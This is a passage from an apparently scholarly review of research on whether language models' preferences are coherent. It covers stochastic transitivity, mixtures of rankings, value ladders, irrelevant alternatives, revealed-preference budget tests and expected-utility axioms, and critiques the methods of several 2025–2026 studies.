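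### Mixtures of orderings

Both conditions assume that the chooser has one ranking and sometimes departs from it. It might instead have several rankings and use a different one each time. Voting theorists have long known that this can produce a majority cycle. Suppose a chooser uses each of three rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking in use | Share of the time | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
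| A, B, C | 1/3 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | A | C | C |
| Overall | | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

Overall, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although each answer follows a transitive ranking.

Regenwetter and colleagues give an example in which this cycle is sensible. A student's adviser chooses between meeting places three times a week, and over time her choices show exactly this cycle because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place closest to it.

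They then describe another adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices contain no cycle, but no mixture of rankings could produce them. He ranks B above A at most 10% of the time and C above B at most 10% of the time. For the remaining 80% or more, his ranking must be A, B, C, so he should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, a mixture requires that

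P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

for every three options, in whatever order we label them.

The conditions therefore give different verdicts on the same choice probabilities:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
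| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A Thurstonian chooser also counts as a mixture, because each draw of its utilities ranks the options. So if a model's choice probabilities fail the mixture condition, the Thurstonian formula cannot fit them exactly.

A chooser with several rankings may lose money even if each of its answers is sensible. If it picks a ranking at random for each offer in the three-trade money pump, it accepts each swap two thirds of the time, so a trader would need 4.5 offers on average to take it once round the cycle.

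When researchers estimate choice probabilities from repeated answers, they also have to allow for sampling error. The usual tests assume that weak stochastic transitivity holds and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that finding no such evidence does not show that the condition holds, since there may simply be too few answers. Toyoda's test starts from the opposite assumption, that the condition fails, and asks whether the data rule this out. With three options and 20 answers per pair, a model that favours A over B, B over C and A over C by 14 answers to 6 would not pass at the usual 5% level. At 15 to 5 it would. (This uses Toyoda's threshold for large samples, so it is only approximate for 20 answers.)

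### Ten Llama models and the gambles

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, applied these conditions from psychology to ten language models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Half were base models and half were post-trained as assistants. The models chose between gambles that psychologists had used to look for cycles in people's preferences.

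In one set, the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00 in four small steps. A person might ignore the tiny difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but notice the larger difference between the first and last gambles and take the better odds, which would make their preferences cyclic.

Song and colleagues used five sets of five gambles and worded each question in six ways, such as writing the odds as a fraction or a percentage. They asked each question in both orders with ten random seeds, which gave 20 answers per pair. For every combination of language model, gamble set and wording, they calculated how much better or worse each condition explained the answers than an unconstrained statistical model did. This gave 600 comparisons, 300 each for weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture.

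They found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11. Ten violated the mixture condition and one violated weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from post-trained models, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the question gave the odds as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign.

A model with no preferences at all would also have passed, so these results don't establish that post-training damages transitivity. For example, a base model that always answers "Gamble 1" would pick each gamble exactly 10 times out of 20, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders. Choice probabilities near one half nearly always satisfy the mixture condition, while only about 5% of all possible sets of probabilities do so for five options. The data would therefore favour the mixture by about 19 to 1 over the unconstrained model. They would provide almost no evidence about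 weak stochastic transitivity, because tiny differences from one half in either direction decide whether it holds. Song and colleagues found the same pattern, with the mixture explaining the base models' answers best.

### Seven moral principles

Between January and April 2026, Wasson and colleagues applied the conditions to five larger and newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They read each choice probability from the first token instead of estimating it by repeated sampling, so a violation can't be a sampling accident. All five models answered without written reasoning.

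The researchers gave the models two one-sentence vignettes at a time and asked which was morally worse. Each vignette violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, an American ambassador in Britain jokes about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty. The researchers sorted the vignettes into six blocks by how severe people had rated them, and presented every pair within a block in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each model.

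They applied three tests to each set. The first was weak stochastic transitivity, which holds if one ranking agrees with every majority choice. The second required the model to follow such a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. In the third, they used a computer to search for a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that reproduces all 21 probabilities.

| Model | One ranking | One ranking at 90% | Mixture |
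|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Seven options form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns of majority choices. Only 5,040 of them, about 0.24%, are transitive. If the majorities were random, we would expect none of the 60 sets to pass the first test, but 36 did. The models' moral choices are therefore far from random, though Wasson and colleagues emphasize that no model passed in all 12 sets.

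I think the failures are milder than they look in the table. A set fails the first test if any of its 35 triads is cyclic, and 15 of the 24 failing sets had only one cyclic triad. Both of GPT-5.2's failures involve the same triad (authority, emotional care and loyalty) in the same block. The test also has no margin for near-ties, so a probability of 0.499 counts against a ranking as much as one of 0.01.

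The mixture test is even stricter when a model is nearly certain. If a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time each, a mixture requires it to pick A over C at least 98% of the time. A model that picked A over C 95% of the time would fail, although its ranking would be clear. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90% test failed the mixture test. So the low total of 13 is good evidence that the models don't exactly follow a mixture of rankings, but not that their choices are disorderly.

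The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 blocks. In eight of the 30, it also changed whether the choices fitted any single ranking. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none.

Some of the changes were drastic. In one block, Grok ranked running over a squirrel on purpose as the worst of the seven acts. When the researchers reversed the order within each pair, Grok ranked it second least bad and most of the ranking flipped, though both rankings passed the test for transitivity.

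### How averaging creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 choice probabilities for each pair of principles, as many studies do at the start, and ran the tests again. Four of the five models now passed both the one-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and they ordered the other five principles almost identically. Llama 4 still failed, with 11 cyclic triads.

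Gemini is the most striking case, because none of its 12 sets passed the mixture test and their average did. A small example shows how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Fails |
| Second set | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Fails |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Passes |

The options rank A, B, C in the first set and C, B, A in the second. Neither set could come from a mixture of rankings, but their average could. The average also satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so a Thurstonian model would fit it well.

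Averaging pulls choice probabilities towards one half, where the mixture condition is easy to meet. If every set being averaged meets the condition, the average does too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. But averaging can either create or destroy weak stochastic transitivity. Wasson and colleagues give an example using the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C. In one set these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which ranks the options A, B, C. In another they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which ranks them B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a majority cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

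In the paper's detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the ranking it gave in the fourth block, in both presentation orders. The paper's statement that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets is therefore wrong for GPT-5.2, though it is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

A mismatch is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if a model had one moral hierarchy and each set measured it with some error, the average could easily differ from every set and still be the best estimate of the hierarchy. The close agreement between four models suggests that the average reflects something real, possibly severity, since people rated the physical-care vignette as worse than the loyalty vignette in every block. Grok's reversals, however, are too large to be small errors around a stable ranking.

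Averaging can't show that the answers were orderly beforehand. The same limit applies to the utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to pooled answers.

### Testing for more than noise

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask whether random noise around one ranking can explain the inconsistencies. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks. In two tasks with right answers, the models judged which of two American cities is larger and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier of two jokes and which of two people a runaway car should hit, a dilemma from the Moral Machine experiment.

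Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels. Models that reason in writing did so before answering.

The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by overall win rate. For every three items in that order, they calculated how far the probability of picking the first over the third fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, then averaged these shortfalls. To estimate how large the average would be from noise alone, they fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two items' win rates, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

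The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. Pooling different wordings or presentation orders could have caused this, so the team repeated the test within each wording and order separately. The excess remained and was largest on the moral task, where the models' median excesses ranged from 0.026 to 0.092. It was sometimes trivial, as with Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where it was statistically significant but only 0.0002.

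Chawla and colleagues conclude from this that no single ranking with independent noise can explain the choices. This conclusion is too strong, because their test also assumes that the noise is the same for every item. They cite the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues as an example of the view they reject, but that model gives each outcome its own variance.

Suppose three options have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 99.5. The Thurstonian formula then gives:

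- A over B: Φ(1/√1) = 0.84
- B over C: Φ(1/√100) = 0.54
- A over C: Φ(2/√100) = 0.58

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 0.84. The violation is large even though the chooser has one ranking and independent noise. The example is extreme, but with the same means and the same variances for A and B, any variance above 3.5 for C breaks the condition. A model could easily be much less certain about some items, such as an obscure isotope or a joke it does not understand, than about others.

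Thurstonian choosers do satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, a condition between the weak and strong ones. It requires the chooser to pick A over C at least as often as it makes the less reliable of the two neighbouring choices (A over B and B over C), a rate of 0.54 here. Thurstonian choosers meet this condition because the probability of each choice rises with the gap between the two means divided by s, the square root of the pair's summed variances. The gap between A and C is the sum of the two neighbouring gaps, while s for A and C is at most the sum of the two neighbouring values of s. The ratio for A and C therefore can't be lower than both neighbouring ratios. Testing this condition would have been fairer to the Thurstonian model.

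Majority cycles are stronger evidence against a single ranking, because the Thurstonian formula rules them out however unequal the variances are. Chawla and colleagues report one in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But their main statistic combines such cycles with milder violations, so it doesn't show how common majority cycles are.

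Some kinds of independent noise can produce even a majority cycle. For example, suppose die A has the faces 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number appearing twice. Every die averages 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. To produce a cycle this way, the noise would need a differently shaped distribution for each option, so it may well be simpler to suppose that the model has several rankings.

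### Predicting choices from several rankings

Chawla and colleagues also tested that explanation directly. In their mixture model, the chooser first picks one of up to five sets of scores, each with its own probability. It then either flips a coin or applies the Bradley–Terry formula to those scores to choose between the two items. The coin flip allows for language models whose responses describe the choice as random. The method estimates an effective number of sets, which depends on how often each is used. Two equally common sets count as 2, while two used 90% and 10% of the time count as about 1.4.

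| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

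The asterisks mark fits where the estimation did not converge properly. In 19 of the 28 combinations, the method clearly found more than one ranking.

Chawla and colleagues interpret the rankings in the moral task as different systems of value, and suggest that models acquire them from training text written by millions of people who disagree. But four of the seven models also appeared to have several rankings of cities by population, even though only one order is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. The researchers call this structured confusion. We can't tell from the same method whether a model's several moral rankings are values or confusion too.

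As a better test, the team left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the statistical models to the rest, and predicted the choice probabilities of the missing pairs. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without the coin flip. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. But the method had found several rankings in nine of the 14 combinations for jokes and cities, so a high effective number of rankings does not guarantee better predictions. In simulations with known answers, the method also became less accurate with five rankings, which makes the highest figures in the table less reliable.

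Multiple rankings apparently do not explain Gemma 4 31B's violations of strong stochastic transitivity on the moral task. The violations exceeded those from simulated noise by about 0.03, yet the mixture model needed only one ranking to fit Gemma's choices. Unequal noise is an obvious alternative explanation. Another is correlated noise, where the scores of related items rise and fall together. The paper acknowledges that its method does not distinguish correlated noise from a mixture of rankings.

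### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings rarely fitted their models' choices, while Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture often predicted their models' choices better than one ranking did. The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Wasson and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five widely used models, such as GPT-5.2 | Seven smaller open-weight models |
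| Options | Seven moral vignettes per set | 50 items per task, moral, comic or factual |
| Written reasoning | Off | On, for models that reason |
| Choice probabilities | Read from the first token | Estimated from repeated answers |
| Data for the mixture | Each presentation order separately | Four wordings and both orders pooled |
| Criterion | A mixture must reproduce every probability | A mixture must predict better than one ranking |

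The results are compatible because the two papers use different criteria. A Bradley–Terry ranking with noise is a mixture of strict rankings, and so is a coin flip. The model Chawla and colleagues use is therefore a special case of the mixtures Wasson and colleagues tested. If no mixture of strict rankings can produce a language model's choice probabilities, Chawla and colleagues' model can't reproduce them exactly either, but it can still come closer than a single ranking.

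Pooling probably matters just as much. Chawla and colleagues separated the wordings and presentation orders when they tested transitivity, but pooled them when they fitted the mixtures. Two of their four joke prompts tell the model that it is a professional comedian. A model with one ranking as a comedian and another without the role would appear to have two rankings, although it used only one under each prompt. When Wasson and colleagues pooled their data, four of their five models also passed the mixture test.

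Refitting the mixtures within a single wording and presentation order would show how many of the rankings come from the prompts. It would also help to know how long a ranking lasts. Regenwetter's adviser keeps the same ranking all day, so three choices on the same day cannot form a cycle. Both studies of language models asked about each pair separately, so they don't show whether a model would keep one ranking if it compared several pairs in the same response.

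## What happens when options are improved, added or priced

A model can rank a fixed list of options consistently and still choose inconsistently when the options change. If it prefers a holiday to a bicycle, it should prefer a better holiday to the bicycle. Adding a third prize that is worse than both should not change its choice between the first two. Several groups tested requirements like these in 2026, and models often failed them even when their pairwise choices contained few cycles.

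### Value ladders

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote each one in seven versions, or tiers, from worst (T1) to best (T7), with the original at T4. In one example, a person is happy for ten minutes at T4. At T1 the person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes, and at T7 they feel more intense happiness than ever before.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new tiers and GPT-5.5 checked them. The researchers kept 100 of 146 ladders, dropping any that GPT-5.5 could not put in the intended order. They tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning. Each model compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death, and answered each question ten times in each presentation order.

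For each ladder and each alternative, the seven win rates form a curve. The main score is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never fall as the tiers improve. Ajayi and colleagues call this strict monotonicity, but even a completely flat curve passes.

A fall matters because it can create a majority cycle. Suppose a model picks T4 over the alligator 70% of the time, but T5 over the alligator only 40% of the time, and picks T5 when it sees the two tiers together. Then T5 beats T4, T4 beats the alligator, and the alligator beats T5.

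A smaller fall need not produce a cycle. Suppose the model picks T5 over T4 90% of the time, T4 over the alligator 80% of the time, and T5 over the alligator 60% of the time. The ranking T5, T4, alligator agrees with every majority, but the fall from 80% to 60% is still hard to explain as noise around one ranking. Moderate stochastic transitivity, which every Thurstonian chooser satisfies, requires the model to pick T5 over the alligator at least 80% of the time, and a mixture of rankings requires at least 70%. A true rate of 60% rules out both. A real fall on a ladder is therefore better evidence against a single noisy ranking than the violations of strong stochastic transitivity that Chawla and colleagues measured.

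When models compared tiers of the same ladder, they picked the better tier 97.3% of the time on average, partly because GPT-5.5 had already removed the confusing ladders. When they compared tiers with the fixed alternatives, only 59.5% of curves never fell as the tiers improved.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
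| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | |
| Mistral Small | | 59.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | |
| GLM-4.5 base model | 10.1% | |

The scores show no clear trend with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This does not fit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models had more coherent preferences. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

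Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score at every size, by 33 points for Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the standard model. It lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's score by 9 points and made little difference to Claude and Nemotron. So most of the evidence that reasoning makes preferences more coherent comes from one family of models.

### How many of the falls are real

A curve fails if it falls even once across the seven tiers. If falls were independent and equally likely at each of the six steps, falls at just 8% of steps would produce the average score of 59.5%.

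Sampling error alone could cause more falls than that. Suppose T4 and T5 are equally attractive, and the model picks each over the alligator with probability 0.5, in 20 independent answers for each. The two counts would tie about 12.5% of the time, and the curve would fall from T4 to T5 in half of the remaining cases, or about 44% of the time. Even if the probabilities were 0.5 for T4 and 0.6 for T5, the curve would fall about 21% of the time.

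Ajayi and colleagues partly answer this. They set the temperature to 0, so the software always picks the model's most likely token, and ten repeats of a question in the same order should give nearly the same answer each time. The 44% figure assumes independent draws, so it does not apply to models that answer immediately. The researchers also report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

But this setting hides how strong a preference is, as it did in the test by Zhao and colleagues. A model with a 51% chance of picking T4 over the alligator, and a 49% chance of picking T5 over it, will always choose T4 and never T5. Its curve falls from 1 to 0, although the underlying probability has changed by only two percentage points. In effect, the 20 answers contain about two pieces of information, one for each presentation order.

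When a model reasons in writing, its answers can vary even at temperature 0, because tiny numerical differences in the computation can change the course of a long text. Sampling error can then make the curve fall even when the model's choices are nearly unanimous. If a model picks each of two equally good tiers with probability 0.98, the curve falls between them about 24% of the time. The probability has to reach 0.999 before that rate drops to 2%.

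The paper's supporting measures show that models do respond to the tiers:

- In 77.2% of curves, a statistical test found a significant rising trend. The test treats the 20 answers as independent, which overstates the evidence when they are near-copies.
- The best-fitting curve that only rises, or only falls, explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average. This gives full credit to a curve that goes steadily the wrong way.
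- A formula based on the tier and the alternative predicted choices on comparisons left out of the fitting. It gave a higher probability to a random win than to a random loss 91.8% of the time, against 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the tiers.

None of these distinguishes a real fall from a trivial one. Ajayi and colleagues define two measures that would, one of which counts the falls too large to be due to chance, but they publish no results for either.

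A curve can pass without showing that the model prefers better tiers. If the alternative is far better or far worse than anything on the ladder, the curve is flat at 0 or 1 and passes automatically. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves never fell, but only 58.0% had a significant rising trend, so at least 22% of its curves passed without clear evidence that better tiers did better. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with significant trends for every GPT-5.4 size (from 82.3% to 70.0% for Mini), so some of the gain from reasoning may come from flatter curves.

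GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the opposite pattern. At least 61% of its curves rose significantly overall and still fell somewhere.

The base model's 10.1% is the least comparable score in the table, because the researchers scored this model from its token probabilities. If they kept those probabilities as the win rates, exact ties would almost never happen and even a tiny dip would make a curve fail. This difference in scoring could explain much of the gap between the base model's score and the others. By the other measures the base model looks orderly, with a significant rising trend in 87.4% of its curves. Ajayi and colleagues present its low score as strong support for the view that base models contain many personas and that post-training selects among them.

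Ajayi and colleagues also found that scores were highest for outcomes about life and species and lowest for personal freedom and religion. They suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text, but the evidence comes from only four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

Individual cases can be more convincing than the averages. GLM-4.5-Hybrid chose ten minutes of mild, low-key happiness over the alligator more often than it chose ten minutes of ordinary happiness over the alligator. It also chose the second most intense happiness more often than the most intense. The first result may be due to style, because the original outcome at T4 is one short sentence and the tiers that Claude wrote are longer and more vivid. The model's preferences would still be incoherent in that case, since its choice would depend on how the outcome is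 written and not on how happy the person is.

The ladder test therefore gives good reason to doubt that a well-fitting utility function will hold for new versions of the same outcomes, but it does not show that 40% of curves contain a real contradiction.

### Adding an option that nobody should want

In its strict form for noisy choosers, the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of picking A rather than B to stay the same when option C is added. A sensible chooser can break this rule if C is attractive, because C may take more choices from whichever of A and B it resembles. A cleaner test makes C worse than both A and B in every respect.

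In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran this test on 12 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The options were investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models answered with a single token and no written reasoning.

The models were very consistent on ordinary pairs. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk than the other. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster used sets of three portfolios where the first two comparisons implied a ranking, and checked whether the third matched it. Random answers would match half the time. The paper's text reports agreement rates from 0.957 to 1.000, but its results table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 0.857.

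These scores are high, but the test is fairly easy because each portfolio has only two numbers, return and risk, and any fixed trade-off between them produces a transitive ranking. The researchers also averaged the log-odds over both presentation orders before scoring the choices, which can hide cases where a model's choice changes with the order.

The models did much worse on two other tests. In one, they chose between two portfolios that were identical except for their labels. A score of 1 means the model split its choices evenly between the labels, and 0 means it always picked the same one. Scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.836, and half the models scored below 0.01. Buchanan and Foster point out that favoring one label costs the investor nothing by itself, because the portfolios are the same.

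In the other test, the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. A score of 1 means the odds between the original two did not change, and a score of 0.3 means they changed by a factor of nearly 6. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Neither a Thurstonian chooser nor a mixture of rankings can produce a change in these odds if it always ranks the third portfolio last.

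However, both scores reward models for having weak preferences. A model that flipped a coin between the two good portfolios would get a perfect score on each test. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how strongly each model's choices respond to differences in value, and for the seven models with open weights the results can be set side by side:

| Model | Strength of response | Identical options | Added inferior option |
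|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

The least decisive model has the best score on both tests, and the most decisive has the worst. If an added option lowers the odds that a model picks its favourite from 1,000 to 1 down to 100 to 1, the model scores only 0.18 but still picks its favourite 99% of the time. Buchanan and Foster accept that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this affects choices only when the model is nearly indifferent between options.

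Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* tested four small open models that recommended films from lists. The models violated transitivity 5% to 13% of the time and the independence of irrelevant alternatives 30% to 59% of the time. They also violated a related rule, contraction consistency, 37% to 65% of the time. Under this rule, a model that recommends a film from a long list should still recommend it after some of the other films are removed.

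Upadhyay concludes that models are much less rational with sets than with pairs. Some of this gap arises because random choices fail the test for sets more often. A recommender that picked at random would produce a cycle in one triad in four, but it would break contraction consistency two times in three when the shorter list had three films. The result still matters in practice because recommenders choose from lists, and a low rate of cycles among pairs does not show that they will do so consistently.

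### Budgets and the efficiency index

Prices allow a more demanding test, because each purchase also shows what else the buyer could have afforded. Suppose apples cost 2 dollars and loaves cost 1 dollar, and a buyer spends 7 dollars on 3 apples and 1 loaf. The buyer could have bought 1 apple and 3 loaves for 5 dollars. If the buyer likes having more of both goods, the purchase shows a strict preference for the first bundle over the second.

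The prices then switch, so apples cost 1 dollar and loaves cost 2. The buyer chooses 1 apple and 3 loaves for 7 dollars, when 3 apples and 1 loaf would have cost 5. This shows a strict preference for the bundle with more loaves, which contradicts the first purchase.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those across longer chains of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function in which more is always better explains them all. *Revealed Rationality* recommends this kind of test for language models because it needs no answer key and uses all the information in the purchases about whether such a function exists.

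Choices either satisfy or violate GARP, so researchers usually add Afriat's efficiency index to measure how severe a violation is. They shrink every budget by the same factor, and count the chosen bundle as preferred to another only if the other would still fit within the smaller budget. The index is the upper limit of the factors at which the contradictions disappear, and it equals 1 for a buyer with no contradictions. Here each rejected bundle cost 5 dollars out of a budget of 7, so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

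Another measure is how much money a trader could take from the buyer. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, describes a trader who sells the buyer each swap the buyer prefers. At the first prices, the buyer chose the apple-heavy bundle, which cost 2 dollars more than the other. At the second prices, the buyer chose the other bundle, which then cost 2 dollars more than the apple-heavy one. The trader can therefore collect 4 dollars, or 29% of the 14 dollars the buyer spent.

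The best-known result for a language model, now old, comes from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, gifts to others, and food. The model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than that of people in similar experiments. There were relatively few budgets, each covering only two goods, which leaves less room for contradictions. For comparison, *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) used data from 154 people who each made 50 choices. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP throughout, and the average index was 0.870.

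A chooser can also easily achieve a high index without weighing the options. One that always spends half its money on each good, or always buys equal quantities of each, will score exactly 1 at any prices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms choose as if they maximise utility, and notes that passing GARP neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning.

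More recent budget tests of language models give mixed results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that models can look rational in one narrow area and fragile in another, and that results depend on the prompt and the model version. It also found no GARP tests of models trained with several newer methods of learning from human preferences, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to current models.

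### Prices in 2026

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses an economic method for valuing things that have no market price. Models advised a person on whether to vote for a tax that would pay for benefits to a watershed, the land that drains into a river. The researchers checked whether support fell as the tax rose.

Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Support fell to zero with Claude Sonnet 5 and to 8% with GPT-5.6 Terra when the tax was $3,000.

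A model that always votes yes is not contradicting itself, since it could just value watersheds very highly. Failures are harder to excuse in a second test, where the models valued both a local watershed and the whole region that contains it. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the watershed. This is the same kind of failure as a falling ladder, because the region includes everything in the watershed. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison, so the newer and larger models did better on this test, unlike on the ladders.

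The price study by Ford and colleagues, which requires a model's dollar amounts to add up, covered Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open-weight models. For each of nine sets of questions, the researchers looked for the dollar value of each item that would best match a model's answers. For five of the six models, no set of values could explain the answers to any of the nine sets of questions, even after the researchers allowed for random variation.

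The misfit was 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, which would rarely matter to a traveller. For hotels it was 18.9% to 44.9%, though the hotel questions had a different structure. The size of a misfit and its statistical significance need to be considered separately. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest misfit for hotels but failed the test in only four of the nine sets, probably because its answers varied more from one call to the next and so gave weaker evidence.

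Ford and colleagues also counted clear reversals, in which a model's separate prices for two items imply that one offer is better, but the model chooses the other when it compares them directly. The number of reversals in 48 comparisons ranged from one for GPT-5.5 to six for Claude Opus 4.8. So the models' dollar amounts are often inconsistent, but this only sometimes changes which offer they would recommend. The study has no human comparison group, and people's stated prices also depend on how someone asks.

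### The axioms for gambles

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not, and the paper concludes that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

The prompts show that the tests measure something narrower. To test completeness, the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a change of answer as a failure, so a model with a strong position bias would count as having incomplete preferences. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a certain 20 dollars and a gamble that paid either 30 or 10 dollars, and raised the chance of the 30 dollars in steps of five percentage points. A model passes if it switches from the certain sum to the gamble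 only once.

In the continuity and independence tests, the prompt also told the model to maximise its monetary gain. With that instruction, every step of the continuity question has a correct answer that a model can find by arithmetic, except for the tie at 50%. The sample independence question is even easier. One option gives a 67% chance of 30 dollars and the other a 67% chance of 20 dollars, and both pay 10 dollars otherwise. The first is better for anyone who prefers more money to less, so this question could not reveal the Allais pattern.

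Reasoning may therefore improve scores mainly by helping models calculate and follow instructions. In other tests, which stated no goal, Tak and colleagues found that a small Qwen model with reasoning still came close to maximising expected winnings. This is better evidence of a default attitude to risk, but the questions involved small sums of money and known odds.

### Training models to be coherent

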